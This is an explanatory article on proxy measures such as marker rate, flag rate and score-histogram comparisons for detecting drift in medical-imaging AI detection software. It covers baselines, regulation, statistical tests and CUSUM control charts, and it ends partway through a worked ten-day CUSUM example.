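# Marker rate and other proxy measures for monitoring AI detection algorithms

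## What a marker rate measures and why manufacturers watch it

Computer-aided detection software analyses a medical image, such as a mammogram or CT scan, and marks places where disease may be present. A hospital may use the same product for years while its scanners, imaging protocols and patients change, and any of these changes can make the software less accurate. The manufacturer therefore needs to know whether the product still works as it did on release. Proof of that often comes months or years after the examination, so manufacturers also track quantities they can count the same day. The simplest is the marker rate, which is the number of places the software marks per fixed number of cases, for example per 100 examinations.

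### From image to score to mark

Current detection algorithms are typically neural networks trained on images from patients with known diagnoses. In a new image, the algorithm identifies candidate regions and gives each a score that rises with its resemblance to diseased tissue in the training images. The manufacturer chooses a threshold, and the software marks every region whose score reaches it. Many products also score the examination as a whole. One is Transpara, a breast-screening product from ScreenPoint Medical. Its record in the US device register, AccessGUDID's *DEVICE* page, lists as outputs the locations of calcification groups (clusters of small calcium deposits) and soft-tissue regions, a score for each, and an exam score.

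Manufacturers set their own scoring scales. Scores from Hologic's Genius AI Detection 2.0 run from 0 to 100, and Hologic recommends treating 22 and above as positive, according to an abstract in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session*. A score of 22 on such a scale does not necessarily mean a 22% chance of cancer.

Lowering the threshold produces more marks, so the software detects more cancers but also raises more false alarms. Some products let the hospital choose the sensitivity setting, including ImageChecker, an older mammography system (Worthy, 2010). Two hospitals with identical software and similar patients can have quite different marker rates because they chose different settings at installation.

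Not every product draws marks. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2023), in *The clinician-AI interface*, catalogued 104 image-interpretation products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Triage products, which move suspicious cases up the radiologist's worklist, made up 59% of them. Their basic output is a yes or no for the whole case, with no location. Another 19% were pure detection products, which overlay marks on the image, and others add a score or category to help with diagnosis. Manufacturers of triage products therefore have no marks to count and can only count flagged cases.

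### Marks per case and cases flagged

"Marker rate" has no settled definition in the research literature, though manufacturers have used a similar term. In August 2007 Hologic publicised a study in which the ImageChecker software correctly marked 99 of 103 breast cancers, with a "false marker rate" of 1.80 false marks per patient (Imaging Technology News, 2007). Ridley (2007), in *CAD systems differ in detecting small noncalcified breast masses*, quotes researchers who compared two systems by their "mass false marker rate". Both terms refer only to false marks, so computing these rates requires knowing which patients had cancer and where. The marker rate used in monitoring counts all marks, right or wrong, and doesn't require that knowledge.

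The denominator also varies. Many papers report false marks per image. A standard screening mammogram has four images, so 1.80 false marks per patient would be 0.45 per image.

The flag rate, by contrast, is the share of cases that the algorithm classifies as suspicious, however many marks each one carries. Suppose that software places 20 marks in 100 examinations. If 20 examinations have one mark each, the flag rate is 20%; if five have four each, it is 5%. The marker rate is the same in both cases. An image artefact that produced many false marks on a few examinations would raise the marker rate sharply but barely change the flag rate.

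Papers use several names for the flag rate. Some call it the positive rate, and some report its complement, the test negativity rate. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, a British study, uses "recall rate", which can be confusing because recall in breast screening ordinarily means that radiologists call a woman back for further tests, and in machine learning it means sensitivity. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for British hospitals from the Royal College of Radiologists, uses both "flagged abnormality rate" and "abnormality flag rate".

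### Why accuracy comes late

A detection algorithm's accuracy is usually measured by its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of disease-free cases it leaves unflagged. Computing either one requires a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of whether each patient had the disease. The Royal College of Radiologists names pathology results or the final patient outcome as the ideal, with the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as alternatives.

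Pathology results take time even when a flagged patient has a biopsy, and unflagged patients are harder to verify. If neither the algorithm nor the radiologist finds anything, nobody takes a tissue sample, and a missed cancer is found only when it causes symptoms or at the next screening round, commonly one to three years later. Sensitivity depends on these missed cancers, so it is the slower of the two numbers to establish. The radiologist's report is available almost at once, but a radiologist can miss the same lesion as the software, and one who has already seen the software's marks can't judge them independently.

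A manufacturer's software can log every score, but the pathology results that show whether a score was right are in the hospital's records, which are subject to rules on patient data. Hugh Harvey of the consultancy Hardian Health said at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology that manufacturers depend on hospitals for clinical feedback and downstream outcome data (DI Europe, *AI after deployment*, 2026).

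A surrogate endpoint is a measure used in place of the outcome that matters because it is faster or cheaper to obtain. A marker rate is one when a manufacturer treats it as a sign of accuracy. How far any surrogate can be trusted depends on how well it has been validated against the outcome itself.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of methods for detecting deterioration in medical AI, formally distinguishes monitoring with known outcomes from monitoring without them. When outcomes are known, the monitor computes an accuracy measure on recent cases and raises an alarm if it has fallen below its value on the validation data by more than a set margin. When outcomes are unknown, the monitor compares the distribution of the algorithm's recent outputs with the distribution from an earlier reference period and raises an alarm if the distance between the two exceeds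 a limit. The second method can start on the day of installation, but it detects only that the outputs have changed, not whether they have become worse.

A flag rate reduces the distribution of scores to one number, the share above the threshold. Onieva, Louis and colleagues (2022), in *Model Drift Analysis in Real-World Use*, tracked such a share monthly for a mammography triage product made by DeepHealth. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* keeps more information by comparing a centre with a reference at each score.

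### What the flag rate consists of

The flag rate, sensitivity and specificity are tied together by arithmetic. Take *N* examinations and let prevalence be the share of them in which disease is present. The number of diseased cases is *N* × prevalence, and the algorithm flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. The number of disease-free cases is *N* × (1 − prevalence), and the algorithm wrongly flags a fraction equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups of flagged cases and dividing by *N* gives

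flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

For a breast-screening programme, suppose a prevalence of 0.6%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. In 100,000 examinations the counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer present | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| No cancer | 9,940 | 89,460 | 99,400 |
| Total | 10,480 | 89,520 | 100,000 |

The flag rate is 10.5%. True detections account for 0.54 percentage points of it, or about one flagged woman in nineteen, and false positives account for the other 9.94 points. Most flags in screening are therefore false positives, and changes in the flag rate mainly reflect changes in specificity. With these figures, losing one percentage point of specificity raises the rate by 0.994 points, while losing one point of sensitivity lowers it by 0.006 points, so the effect of specificity is about 166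 times as large.

This follows from the low prevalence in screening and does not hold everywhere. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same algorithm would flag 26 of every 100 cases, and 18 of those 26 flags would be correct.

Similarly, the average number of marks per case is the prevalence times the average number in diseased cases, plus (1 − prevalence) times the average number in disease-free cases. If ImageChecker's rate of 1.80 false marks per patient held in a screening population, it would make 180 false marks per 100 women. The 0.6 cancers expected among those women would add little more than one true mark, even if the software marked each cancer in two views. So in screening, the total marker rate nearly equals the "false marker rate" of 2007, but only the total can be measured without knowing anyone's diagnosis.

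A count of flagged cases does not show whether the algorithm marked the cancer itself, because the formula counts a case with cancer as a true positive even if the only mark was on healthy tissue elsewhere in the breast. In the study of Genius AI Detection in the European Society of Radiology abstract, a breast radiologist reviewed every AI-positive case to check whether the marks lay where the cancer later appeared.

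### Kinds of drift

Drift can mean any change over time in the images, the patients, the algorithm's outputs or its accuracy. In a 2025 request for comments on monitoring, the FDA treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as rough synonyms. Guan and colleagues distinguish them by what changes and what stays fixed, which matters here because the flag rate responds differently to each.

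In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and disease stays the same. An example is a model that developers trained on elderly patients and a hospital then uses on younger ones. New scanners and new image processing also change the inputs, although the patients stay the same. In both cases, sensitivity and specificity can change, and the flag rate can change with them.

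Label shift is a change in disease prevalence, such as during an outbreak, without a change in how diseased or healthy patients look. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so the flag rate changes for a harmless reason. In the screening example, doubling the prevalence to 1.2% would raise the flag rate from 10.5% to 11.0%.

Concept shift changes what counts as disease without changing the inputs, for instance when new clinical guidelines assign a different label to the same findings. A fixed algorithm's outputs depend only on the images it receives, so if the mix of images stays the same, the flag rate does too, even if accuracy has changed.

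Guan and colleagues also describe calibration drift, in which predicted probabilities stop matching the frequency of disease. A model built at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may understate the risk at a hospital where 20% do. They cite a nine-year study in which models for acute kidney injury continued to rank patients well while their probabilities became unreliable. Drift can be gradual or sudden, and their review notes that a slow decline may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring.

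### How hospitals monitor at present

Manufacturers need proxies partly because few hospitals appear to routinely compare the algorithm's output with diagnoses and share the results. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI at all, largely because their projects were still in early validation. The most common method was to go back over past cases manually and compare the AI result with the radiology report, though much of that experience came from evaluations before deployment. One American radiologist used language-processing software to extract diagnoses from reports, which makes it feasible to check more cases but introduces some errors.

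The radiologists complained most about a lack of time and staff. Several also distrusted the agree-or-disagree button that some products offer, because busy readers skip it and those who use it tend to record errors but not normal cases. One participant had received neither monitoring suggestions nor a feedback mechanism from the vendor. Another said the biggest obstacle was agreeing with the hospital's data-protection officials on what to share. Statistical monitoring of outputs was rare, although four participants thought methods without a reference standard could supplement other monitoring methods.

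Sixteen interviews cannot yield a percentage for the profession. Chow and colleagues approached 36 radiologists with experience of or interest in AI, and the interviewer already knew nine of those who took part. If the sample is biased, it is probably biased towards people who take monitoring seriously. The study interviewed no manufacturers, so it provides no evidence of what they do. A larger 2022 survey, which Chow and colleagues cite, had a similar finding about hospitals, with 58.4% of 185 respondents not comparing the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

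### What the law requires after sale

The main law in the European Union is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025), a consensus paper of the European Society of Radiology, sets out its provisions. Article 83 requires a manufacturer to run a surveillance system proportionate to the device's risk and to collect data on quality, performance and safety throughout the device's life. Articles 87 to 89 require it to report serious incidents, look for trends in minor ones and investigate. The manufacturer must also gather clinical data in routine use to confirm that the device performs as claimed. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk products apply, Article 72 of that Act adds a monitoring system specific to AI, and hospitals have their own duties, such as watching for unexpected outputs and keeping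 logs for at least six months. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the duties under the two laws overlap.

None of these provisions requires a marker rate or any other particular measure. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, a study of a skin-lesion product, calls the surveillance requirements "not specific" and notes that manufacturers disclose little about how they meet them. In its 2025 paper on the AI Act, *Guiding AI in radiology*, the European Society of Radiology offered to help define which data to collect for which use, so this was evidently still undecided.

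The Society's consensus paper tried to fill part of the gap. Fourteen experts voted in two rounds on 13 draft statements, and 12 reached the required 75% agreement. Under the approved statements, manufacturers should publish baseline accuracy figures with confidence intervals, show hospitals continuously collected performance data on a shared platform, and present a review about every six to twelve months. Institutions should be responsible for data collection rather than relying on individual doctors' goodwill. The experts called for accuracy figures but did not settle what a manufacturer should do in the years when it lacks the diagnoses needed to calculate them. Cuocolo and colleagues conclude that post-market duties exist in principle but have not been put into practice because requirements and standards remain unclear.

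American law gives the regulator more discretion. Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order the maker of a device already on sale to collect and study performance data, according to Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that routine surveillance concentrates on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths. A gradual loss of accuracy may not cause anything that people recognise as one of these events. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) point out in *FDA Oversight* that the agency's frameworks date from a time when devices were static.

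In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), FDA asked manufacturers and hospitals which performance indicators they use and what triggers a closer look, and stated that the request was not guidance. The agency's own research programme, described in *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*, is still developing ways to detect changed inputs and monitor outputs.

MedTech Dive found that the more than 100 replies were divided over who should do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association wanted monitoring requirements for manufacturers, because many hospitals lack the staff. AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, wanted the FDA to rely on its existing quality rules and argued that no single approach suits all devices. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association went further and suggested that locked models, which do not change by themselves after release, might need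 no post-market monitoring. That argument is weak for imaging, because changes in scanners, protocols and patients are the usual causes of covariate and label shift, and locking the model does not prevent them.

Professional bodies come closest to naming the measure. A joint statement by radiology societies, which AuntMinnie quotes, suggests watching for "major deviations in month-to-month diagnostic event frequencies" and raising an alert when the frequencies leave normal bounds. The Royal College of Radiologists lists the flagged abnormality rate among the metrics a hospital might request from its supplier, and accepts it as a proxy for detecting drift between full audits against a reference standard. It leaves each hospital to decide how often to run those audits and how large a change should prompt action.

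## Choosing the baseline

A count of marks or flags is informative only when compared with a normal value, called the baseline. A manufacturer can take the baseline from its own pre-release test data (a factory baseline) or from the hospital's first weeks or months of use (a local baseline).

Comparing the marker rate with the factory baseline can reveal a problem that was present from the first day, such as a wrongly set threshold or scanner images that the software handles badly. A local baseline misses such problems because it records the faulty rate as normal. However, the factory data may come from older patients, other scanners or another country, so a hospital whose software works properly can still look abnormal. A local baseline avoids this because it is based on the hospital's own patients.

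### A factory baseline and its limits

ScreenPoint Medical builds a baseline into Transpara's exam score, which runs from 1 to 10. The company calibrates the scale on screening mammograms without abnormalities so that about 10% of them get each score, as *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* explains for version 1.4. Cancers are rare in screening, so about 10% of all screening examinations should score 10. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* describes the same rule for version 1.7.

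An Australian service had a rate close to this figure. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reports that 798 (10.6%) of the 7,533 women who attended their first screen in 2017 and received a score scored 10. The software could not score another 296 examinations for technical reasons, and including them in the denominator lowers the rate to 10.2%. The difference is small here, but it would matter at a hospital where many examinations go unscored.

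A new software version can change the baseline even if the patients stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 examinations. The share scoring 10 was similar, at 10.1% with the old version and 10.7% with the new one, but the share scoring 2 rose from 5.0% to 9.1%. After such an update, a monitor that counts only the top score would show almost no change, while one that compares the whole distribution could raise an alarm caused by the update rather than by anything at the hospital.

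Changing the threshold also makes the factory flag rate obsolete. For software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays, the Stop TB Partnership warns that no single threshold gives the same results across products, versions and uses. The World Health Organization advises programmes to calibrate the threshold locally and then monitor, among other things, the proportion of images the software reads as abnormal. A programme that follows this advice has to start its baseline after calibration.

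### A shift present from the first day

In Google's trial in British breast screening, the AI flagged a much larger share of women for recall than it had in retrospective data, a difference that a purely local baseline would have missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran the software at two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024 without letting it influence anyone's care. The researchers had set a threshold for each service using historical images from about 2016. In retrospective data from five services, the AI flagged 6.5% of women for recall. About two weeks into the live trial, it flagged 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

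If the team had used those two weeks as the baseline, it would have treated AI recall rates of 11.3% and 12.3% as normal. It noticed the problem because it had set a target in advance that the AI's recall rate should be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After the team adjusted the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Human readers' rate was now 4.7% in both services, so the first service just met the target and the second was still more than three points over it.

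The AI still ranked cancers above healthy breasts about as well as before. The area under the ROC curve, the usual measure of this, was 0.98 in both the retrospective and the live data. The problem was therefore mainly the position of the threshold. Newer scanners probably contributed. In the retrospective data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. Kelly and colleagues also point to differences in case mix. The team had chosen each threshold for the specific service, so a baseline can be years out of date even when it comes from the right hospital.

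### Test sets with added cancers

An ordinary screening sample contains few cancers, so researchers who want to measure sensitivity usually add cancer cases to the test set. This enrichment doesn't necessarily distort sensitivity or specificity, but it does distort the flag rate, which depends on prevalence.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, assembled mammograms from 758 women screened at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Half of the women had a breast cancer diagnosis within two years. Insight MMG, a detection product from Lunit, flagged 276 of the 758 examinations on its own, or 36%. It flagged 261 of the 379 cancers, a sensitivity of 69%, and left 364 of the 379 healthy women unflagged, a specificity of 96%. At a screening prevalence of 0.6%, the flag rate formula gives

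0.006 × 0.689 + 0.994 × 0.0396 ≈ 0.043,

or about 4%. A manufacturer that used 36% as its baseline would see a normal screening service at 4% and suspect that the software had stopped working. It could also overlook a real fault. If false positives tripled, the flag rate would rise to about 12%, still far below the supposed baseline.

Since most flags in screening are false positives, the 4% depends heavily on how the study chose its cancer-free cases. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues drew them at random from women who stayed healthy for two years, which suits this purpose. Choosing women whom radiologists had recalled and then cleared would probably have lowered the specificity and made the predicted rate too high. They also used a threshold that an earlier study had set to match radiologists' specificity in ordinary screening.

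The converted figure is a reasonable first estimate for a similar screening service, but it is too uncertain to use as a precise baseline. Of the healthy women, 64% were aged 40 to 55, against 40% of the women with cancer, so a programme that invites only women over 50 might have a different rate. All the images came from Hologic equipment between 2010 and 2013. With only 15 false positives, sampling error alone leaves the false-positive rate anywhere between roughly 2% and 6%.

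### Therapixel's score histograms

Therapixel, a French maker of breast-screening software, has published a worked example of a factory baseline that uses the whole score distribution. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* covers 36,581 records collected from four US centres between April 2021 and December 2022. The software scores suspicion from 1 (low) to 10 (high).

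The researchers took the baseline from an evaluation that Therapixel had conducted for regulatory purposes, on examinations not used to develop the algorithm. They made a separate reference histogram for each combination of software version, image type (two-dimensional mammography or three-dimensional tomosynthesis) and scanner maker. The three references that matched the four centres contained 13,433, 25,330 and 14,187 examinations, all from Hologic scanners between 2006 and 2019. The paper does not give the share of cancers in them, so a reader cannot check whether cancers were over-represented.

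To compare a centre with its reference, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation of the two histograms. Let *p*ᵢ be the number of cases with score *i* at the centre, *q*ᵢ the number in the reference, and *p̄* and *q̄* the averages over the ten scores. Then

*r* = Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)(*q*ᵢ − *q̄*) / √[Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)² × Σ(*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)²].

A correlation of 1 means the histograms have the same shape. Under Therapixel's rule, a value below 0.95 triggers an investigation. The researchers also compared each centre with a deliberately wrong reference, such as one from Fuji scanners, to see whether the correlation would fall.

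| Centre | Records | Matched reference, whole period | Matched reference, lowest month | Wrong reference | Chi-squared p-value, wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-1 | 18,470 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.714 | 0.026 |
| US-2 | 6,227 | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.825 | 0.320 |
| US-3 | 11,100 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.707 | 0.221 |
| US-4 | 784 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.364 | 0.026 |

For US-1, the paper reports 0.374 against a Fuji reference in its text and 0.714 against a Hologic tomosynthesis reference in its table. Both values are well below the alert line.

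Over the whole period, every matched correlation is above 0.95 and every mismatched one is below it. The method can therefore be a useful check at installation for gross mix-ups of scanner maker, image type or software version. The test was fairly easy, though. The researchers report no real malfunction at any centre, and they chose the alert threshold from the same data. A threshold of 0.9 separated the two groups best, but they raised it to 0.95 to be more conservative.

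The lowest monthly correlation at US-2 was 0.923, low enough that Therapixel's own rule would have required an investigation. The paper does not explain that month's result and concludes that the AI behaved as expected at all four centres.

The correlation is also a poor guide to the flag rate. It was much higher at US-3 than at US-2, but the share of cases scoring 8 or more was about two percentage points above the reference at both. The average score was 0.16 points above the reference at US-3 but hardly differed from it at US-2, where the lower correlation came mostly from cases moving among scores 2 to 6.

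To measure severity, the researchers added the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of score points that cases would have to move to turn one histogram into the other. Suppose 20% of cases score 4 and half of them change. If that half moves to 5, the distance is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points, and if it moves to 10, the distance is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points. The researchers divided the distance by 9, its largest possible value, so that it ranges from 0 to 1.

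The Wasserstein distance has no sign, so a fall in scores counts as much as a rise, and someone still has to check the direction of the change. Therapixel's researchers regard a pattern of fewer scores above 7 and more below 4 as dangerous because it may mean missed cancers. They did not set an alert limit for the distance.

### The chi-squared test

The researchers also used a chi-squared test, which gives the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the centre and the reference had the same underlying distribution. With matched references, the test found no significant difference at any centre, which the paper presents as further evidence that the software was working. With the wrong references, it missed two of the four mismatches, including US-2, where the reference came from another scanner maker and the centre had 6,227 records.

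The likely explanation is that the researchers ran the chi-squared test on percentages instead of counts. The paper lists the difference between US-2 and its matched reference at each score. These differences add up to zero, as differences in percentage points should, and their absolute values add up to 28.44. The chi-squared statistic must therefore be at least the number of cases times 0.2844². With 6,227 cases, that is 504, or about 400 after allowing for sampling error in the reference. With ten scores, anything above 17 is significant at the 5% level.

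The published p-values for US-2 with its matched reference are 0.346 in the text and 0.616 in a table. These correspond to statistics of about 10 and 7. The test would give values of that size if each histogram contained only 100 cases.

On the real counts, US-2 and US-3 would each differ significantly from their matched references, so the paper's finding of no significant difference does not hold. The software was not necessarily failing there, because with thousands of records a chi-squared test detects differences too small to matter. A monitor therefore also needs a limit on the size of the difference.

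Therapixel's researchers acknowledge that their references describe one region of the United States, so a centre with a different population could show a large and significant difference even if the software works properly. They suggest building references from more varied populations and giving hospitals a dashboard of deviations to compare with changes in their patients' average age or ethnic origins.

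### Other ways to compare histograms

Outside medicine, companies often use the population stability index (PSI). If *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are now the shares of cases at each score, then

PSI = Σ(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and a PSI of 0.25 or more requires action. Ba (2026) objects in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these cut-offs do not depend on sample size. When nothing has changed, the average PSI for ten scores is about 9 × (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *n* is the number of cases in the baseline and *m* is the number in the new period.

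A PSI cut-off of 0.10 is too strict for Therapixel's centre US-4 and far too lax for its centre US-1, because their monthly volumes differ so much. US-4 recorded about 87 cases a month, so its PSI would average about 0.10 through chance alone, and nearly half of all months would count as a "moderate change". US-1 recorded about 1,700 cases a month, so chance would push its PSI above 0.011 in only one month in twenty.

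In the same formula, the 1/*n* from the baseline remains however many new cases the hospital collects, so a short local baseline is a lasting problem. Treating a small baseline as exact also leads to false alarms. Ba calculates that, with five categories and samples of equal size, doing so raises the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 31.5%.

The PSI also becomes undefined if any score has no cases in one of the two periods. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, doesn't have this problem, and Ba recommends it when some categories are small.

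Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. For the two Transpara versions, the published counts give a PSI of about 0.04, which by convention indicates little change. The Pearson correlation of the same two histograms is about 0.13, which would be a severe deviation under Therapixel's rule. Transpara's histogram is nearly flat by design, so the correlation mainly reflects small irregularities. A correlation limit of 0.95 may suit Therapixel's product, but other manufacturers can't assume it suits theirs.

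### Monitoring sites separately or together

A manufacturer with many customers can compare each hospital with a baseline or pool all the results. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) compares these options in a simulation. The monitored model uses breast MRI to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a tumour. It is not a detection algorithm, but the monitoring needs only its output probabilities.

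The researchers treated four data sources as four hospitals, added artificial drift to their outputs and tried 27 combinations of drift strength, drift duration and batch size. Every monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The F1 score in the last column combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that were correct.

| What the monitor compared | Drifting batches detected | Clean batches without an alarm | F1 score |
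|---|---|---|---|
| All sites pooled, with the full evaluation set | 55% | 93% | 0.671 |
| Each site, with the full evaluation set | 90% | 65% | 0.723 |
| Each site, with its own part of the evaluation set | 86% | 86% | 0.774 |
| Each site, with its own first batch in use | 66% | 80% | 0.685 |
| Each site, with a gradually adapted reference | 82% | 79% | 0.743 |

Pooling produced few false alarms but missed 45% of the drifting batches, presumably because normal results from other sites diluted the change. Comparing each site with the full evaluation set, which corresponds to a factory baseline, caught most of the drift but produced false alarms in 35% of clean batches, as expected when a baseline describes other patients. Using the first batch at each site, the simplest local baseline, did only slightly better than pooling.

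Each site's own part of the evaluation set gave the best results, but a newly installed hospital will rarely have contributed to the factory data. Rafael-Palou and colleagues designed the adapted reference for that situation. It starts as the factory distribution and takes in more and more of the hospital's own results:

reference = λ × factory distribution + (1 − λ) × site distribution,

where λ shrinks over time. The monitor updates the reference only when it detects no drift, to keep faulty results out. A decline slow enough to escape detection in every batch could still enter it.

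The ranking is tentative. Two sites had only 11 and 14 reference cases, and the spread of results within each scheme was larger than most of the differences between schemes. The researchers also assumed that the outputs were free of drift before they inserted any. The simulation therefore did not test a fault present from the first day, as happened in Google's trial. A local baseline is weakest against that kind of fault.

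### What a baseline record should state

A manufacturer can use more than one baseline. It can compare the first weeks at a hospital with the factory baseline, investigate any gap and correct the threshold if necessary before setting the local baseline. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement from five radiology societies, suggest that hospitals define the characteristics of their input images when they accept a product and watch for departures from those characteristics. They also see value in comparing a hospital with its own history and with other institutions that use the same software.

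Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, propose a fuller local profile. They model it on the antibiogram, a hospital's summary of which antibiotics work against its local bacteria. Their profile includes accuracy, which requires diagnoses. For a marker rate or flag rate, the record needs at least the following:

- The product, software version and threshold. A change in any of them calls for a new baseline, and Brady and colleagues warn hospitals not to assume that the benefits of a new version will carry over to their own practice.
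- The scanner makers and models, the image type and the image-processing software, with separate figures for each scanner model where numbers allow.
- The dates and the number of examinations.
- Which examinations count, including whether they are first or repeat screens and how the record treats those that the software could not process. Even two groups within one study can differ. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal in one group and 53.3% in the other, which the researchers attribute to how radiologists chose to read.
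- The patients' ages, their reasons for the examination and the share with cancer. For a factory test set, the record should also state how the researchers selected the cases without cancer.
- The number of cases at each score and the number of marks per case. Percentages alone are not enough, because a valid significance test needs the counts.
- The comparison measure and alert limit, and the data from which the manufacturer derived the limit.
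- The evidence that the software was working properly during the baseline period, such as agreement with the factory baseline or a comparison with the radiologists' own recall rate.

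## Telling a change from chance

A hospital's flag rate varies from day to day even when nothing is wrong, because each day brings different patients. If the long-run rate is *p* and the software reads *n* cases a day, the standard deviation of the daily rate, which measures its typical distance from *p*, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With a baseline of 10%, the standard deviation of the daily rate is 1.5 percentage points at a hospital with 400 cases a day and 4.7 points at one with 40. A daily rate of 15% would be an ordinary result at the smaller hospital, about one standard deviation above the baseline. At the larger hospital, it would be more than three standard deviations above, which rarely happens by chance.

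At the smaller hospital, one day's results aren't enough to detect even a total failure. Working software that normally flags 10% of cases will, by chance, flag none of the day's 40 cases on about one day in 68. Two such days in a row would occur by chance only about once in 4,600 pairs of days, so they would be strong evidence of a fault. The hospital could instead calculate the rate once a month. Over 20 working days, the standard deviation falls to about 1.1 percentage points, but a fault that began early in the month would go unnoticed until the end.

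### Why marks vary more than flags

The usual starting point for a count is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that marks appear independently. Its standard deviation is the square root of the average. If software makes 20 marks per 100 examinations on average, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and under a conventional limit of three standard deviations, any total from 7 to 33 would be normal. Chance alone would produce a total outside that range about once in 300 batches of 100.

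In practice, marks cluster because one lesion or artefact can produce several. If 5% of examinations have four marks each and the rest have none, the average is still 20 per 100 examinations, but the standard deviation rises to 8.7. About one batch in ten then falls outside the Poisson limits even though nothing has changed.

A manufacturer can avoid these false alarms by estimating the standard deviation from the daily totals in the baseline period instead of using a formula. This also helps with the flag rate, which varies more than the formula predicts if, for example, the hospital sees higher-risk patients on certain weekdays.

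### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time and shows limits that trigger an investigation when crossed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends these charts for medical AI to separate ordinary variation from variation with a specific cause. The simplest type, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single day's value is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. It catches large, sudden changes quickly, but because it uses each day's value separately, a long run of slightly high days may never trigger an alarm.

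The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations. To detect a rise in the flag rate, the monitor does the following each day:

1. Subtract the baseline from the day's rate and divide by the standard deviation. The result, *z*, is the day's deviation in standard deviations.
2. Add *z* to the previous day's sum and subtract a fixed allowance, *k*.
3. If the new sum is below zero, set it to zero.
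4. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a limit, *h*.

As a formula, the sum on day *i* is

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *z*ᵢ − *k*).

A second sum, with −*z* in place of *z*, detects falls. Most users run both.

Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, that a plain running total drifts further and further from zero even when the process is stable. Subtracting the allowance, *k*, every day pulls the sum back down, so only a lasting rise can push it up. The best *k* is half the change the user wants to detect, so *k* = 0.5 suits a change of one standard deviation.

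Setting negative sums to zero prevents earlier good results from hiding a later problem. In *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) simulated surgeons whose patients had an expected death rate of 10% and inserted six deaths in a row after 93 patients. By the 100th patient, a CUSUM was over its limit in every simulation, while a chart that kept the full running total was over its limit in only 32%, because good early results had lowered the total.

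### A ten-day example

For example, a hospital with 400 cases a day and a baseline of 10% expects 40 flags a day, with a standard deviation of 6. The chart uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

| Day | Flagged cases | Flag rate | *z* | Sum for rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 10.75% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 34 | 8.5% | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 | 11.5% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 37 | 9.25% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 49 | 12.25% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
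| 6 | 52 | 13.0% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 43 | 10.75% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 52 | 13.0% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 46 | 11.5% | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 52 | 13.0% | 2.0 | 6.0 (alarm) |

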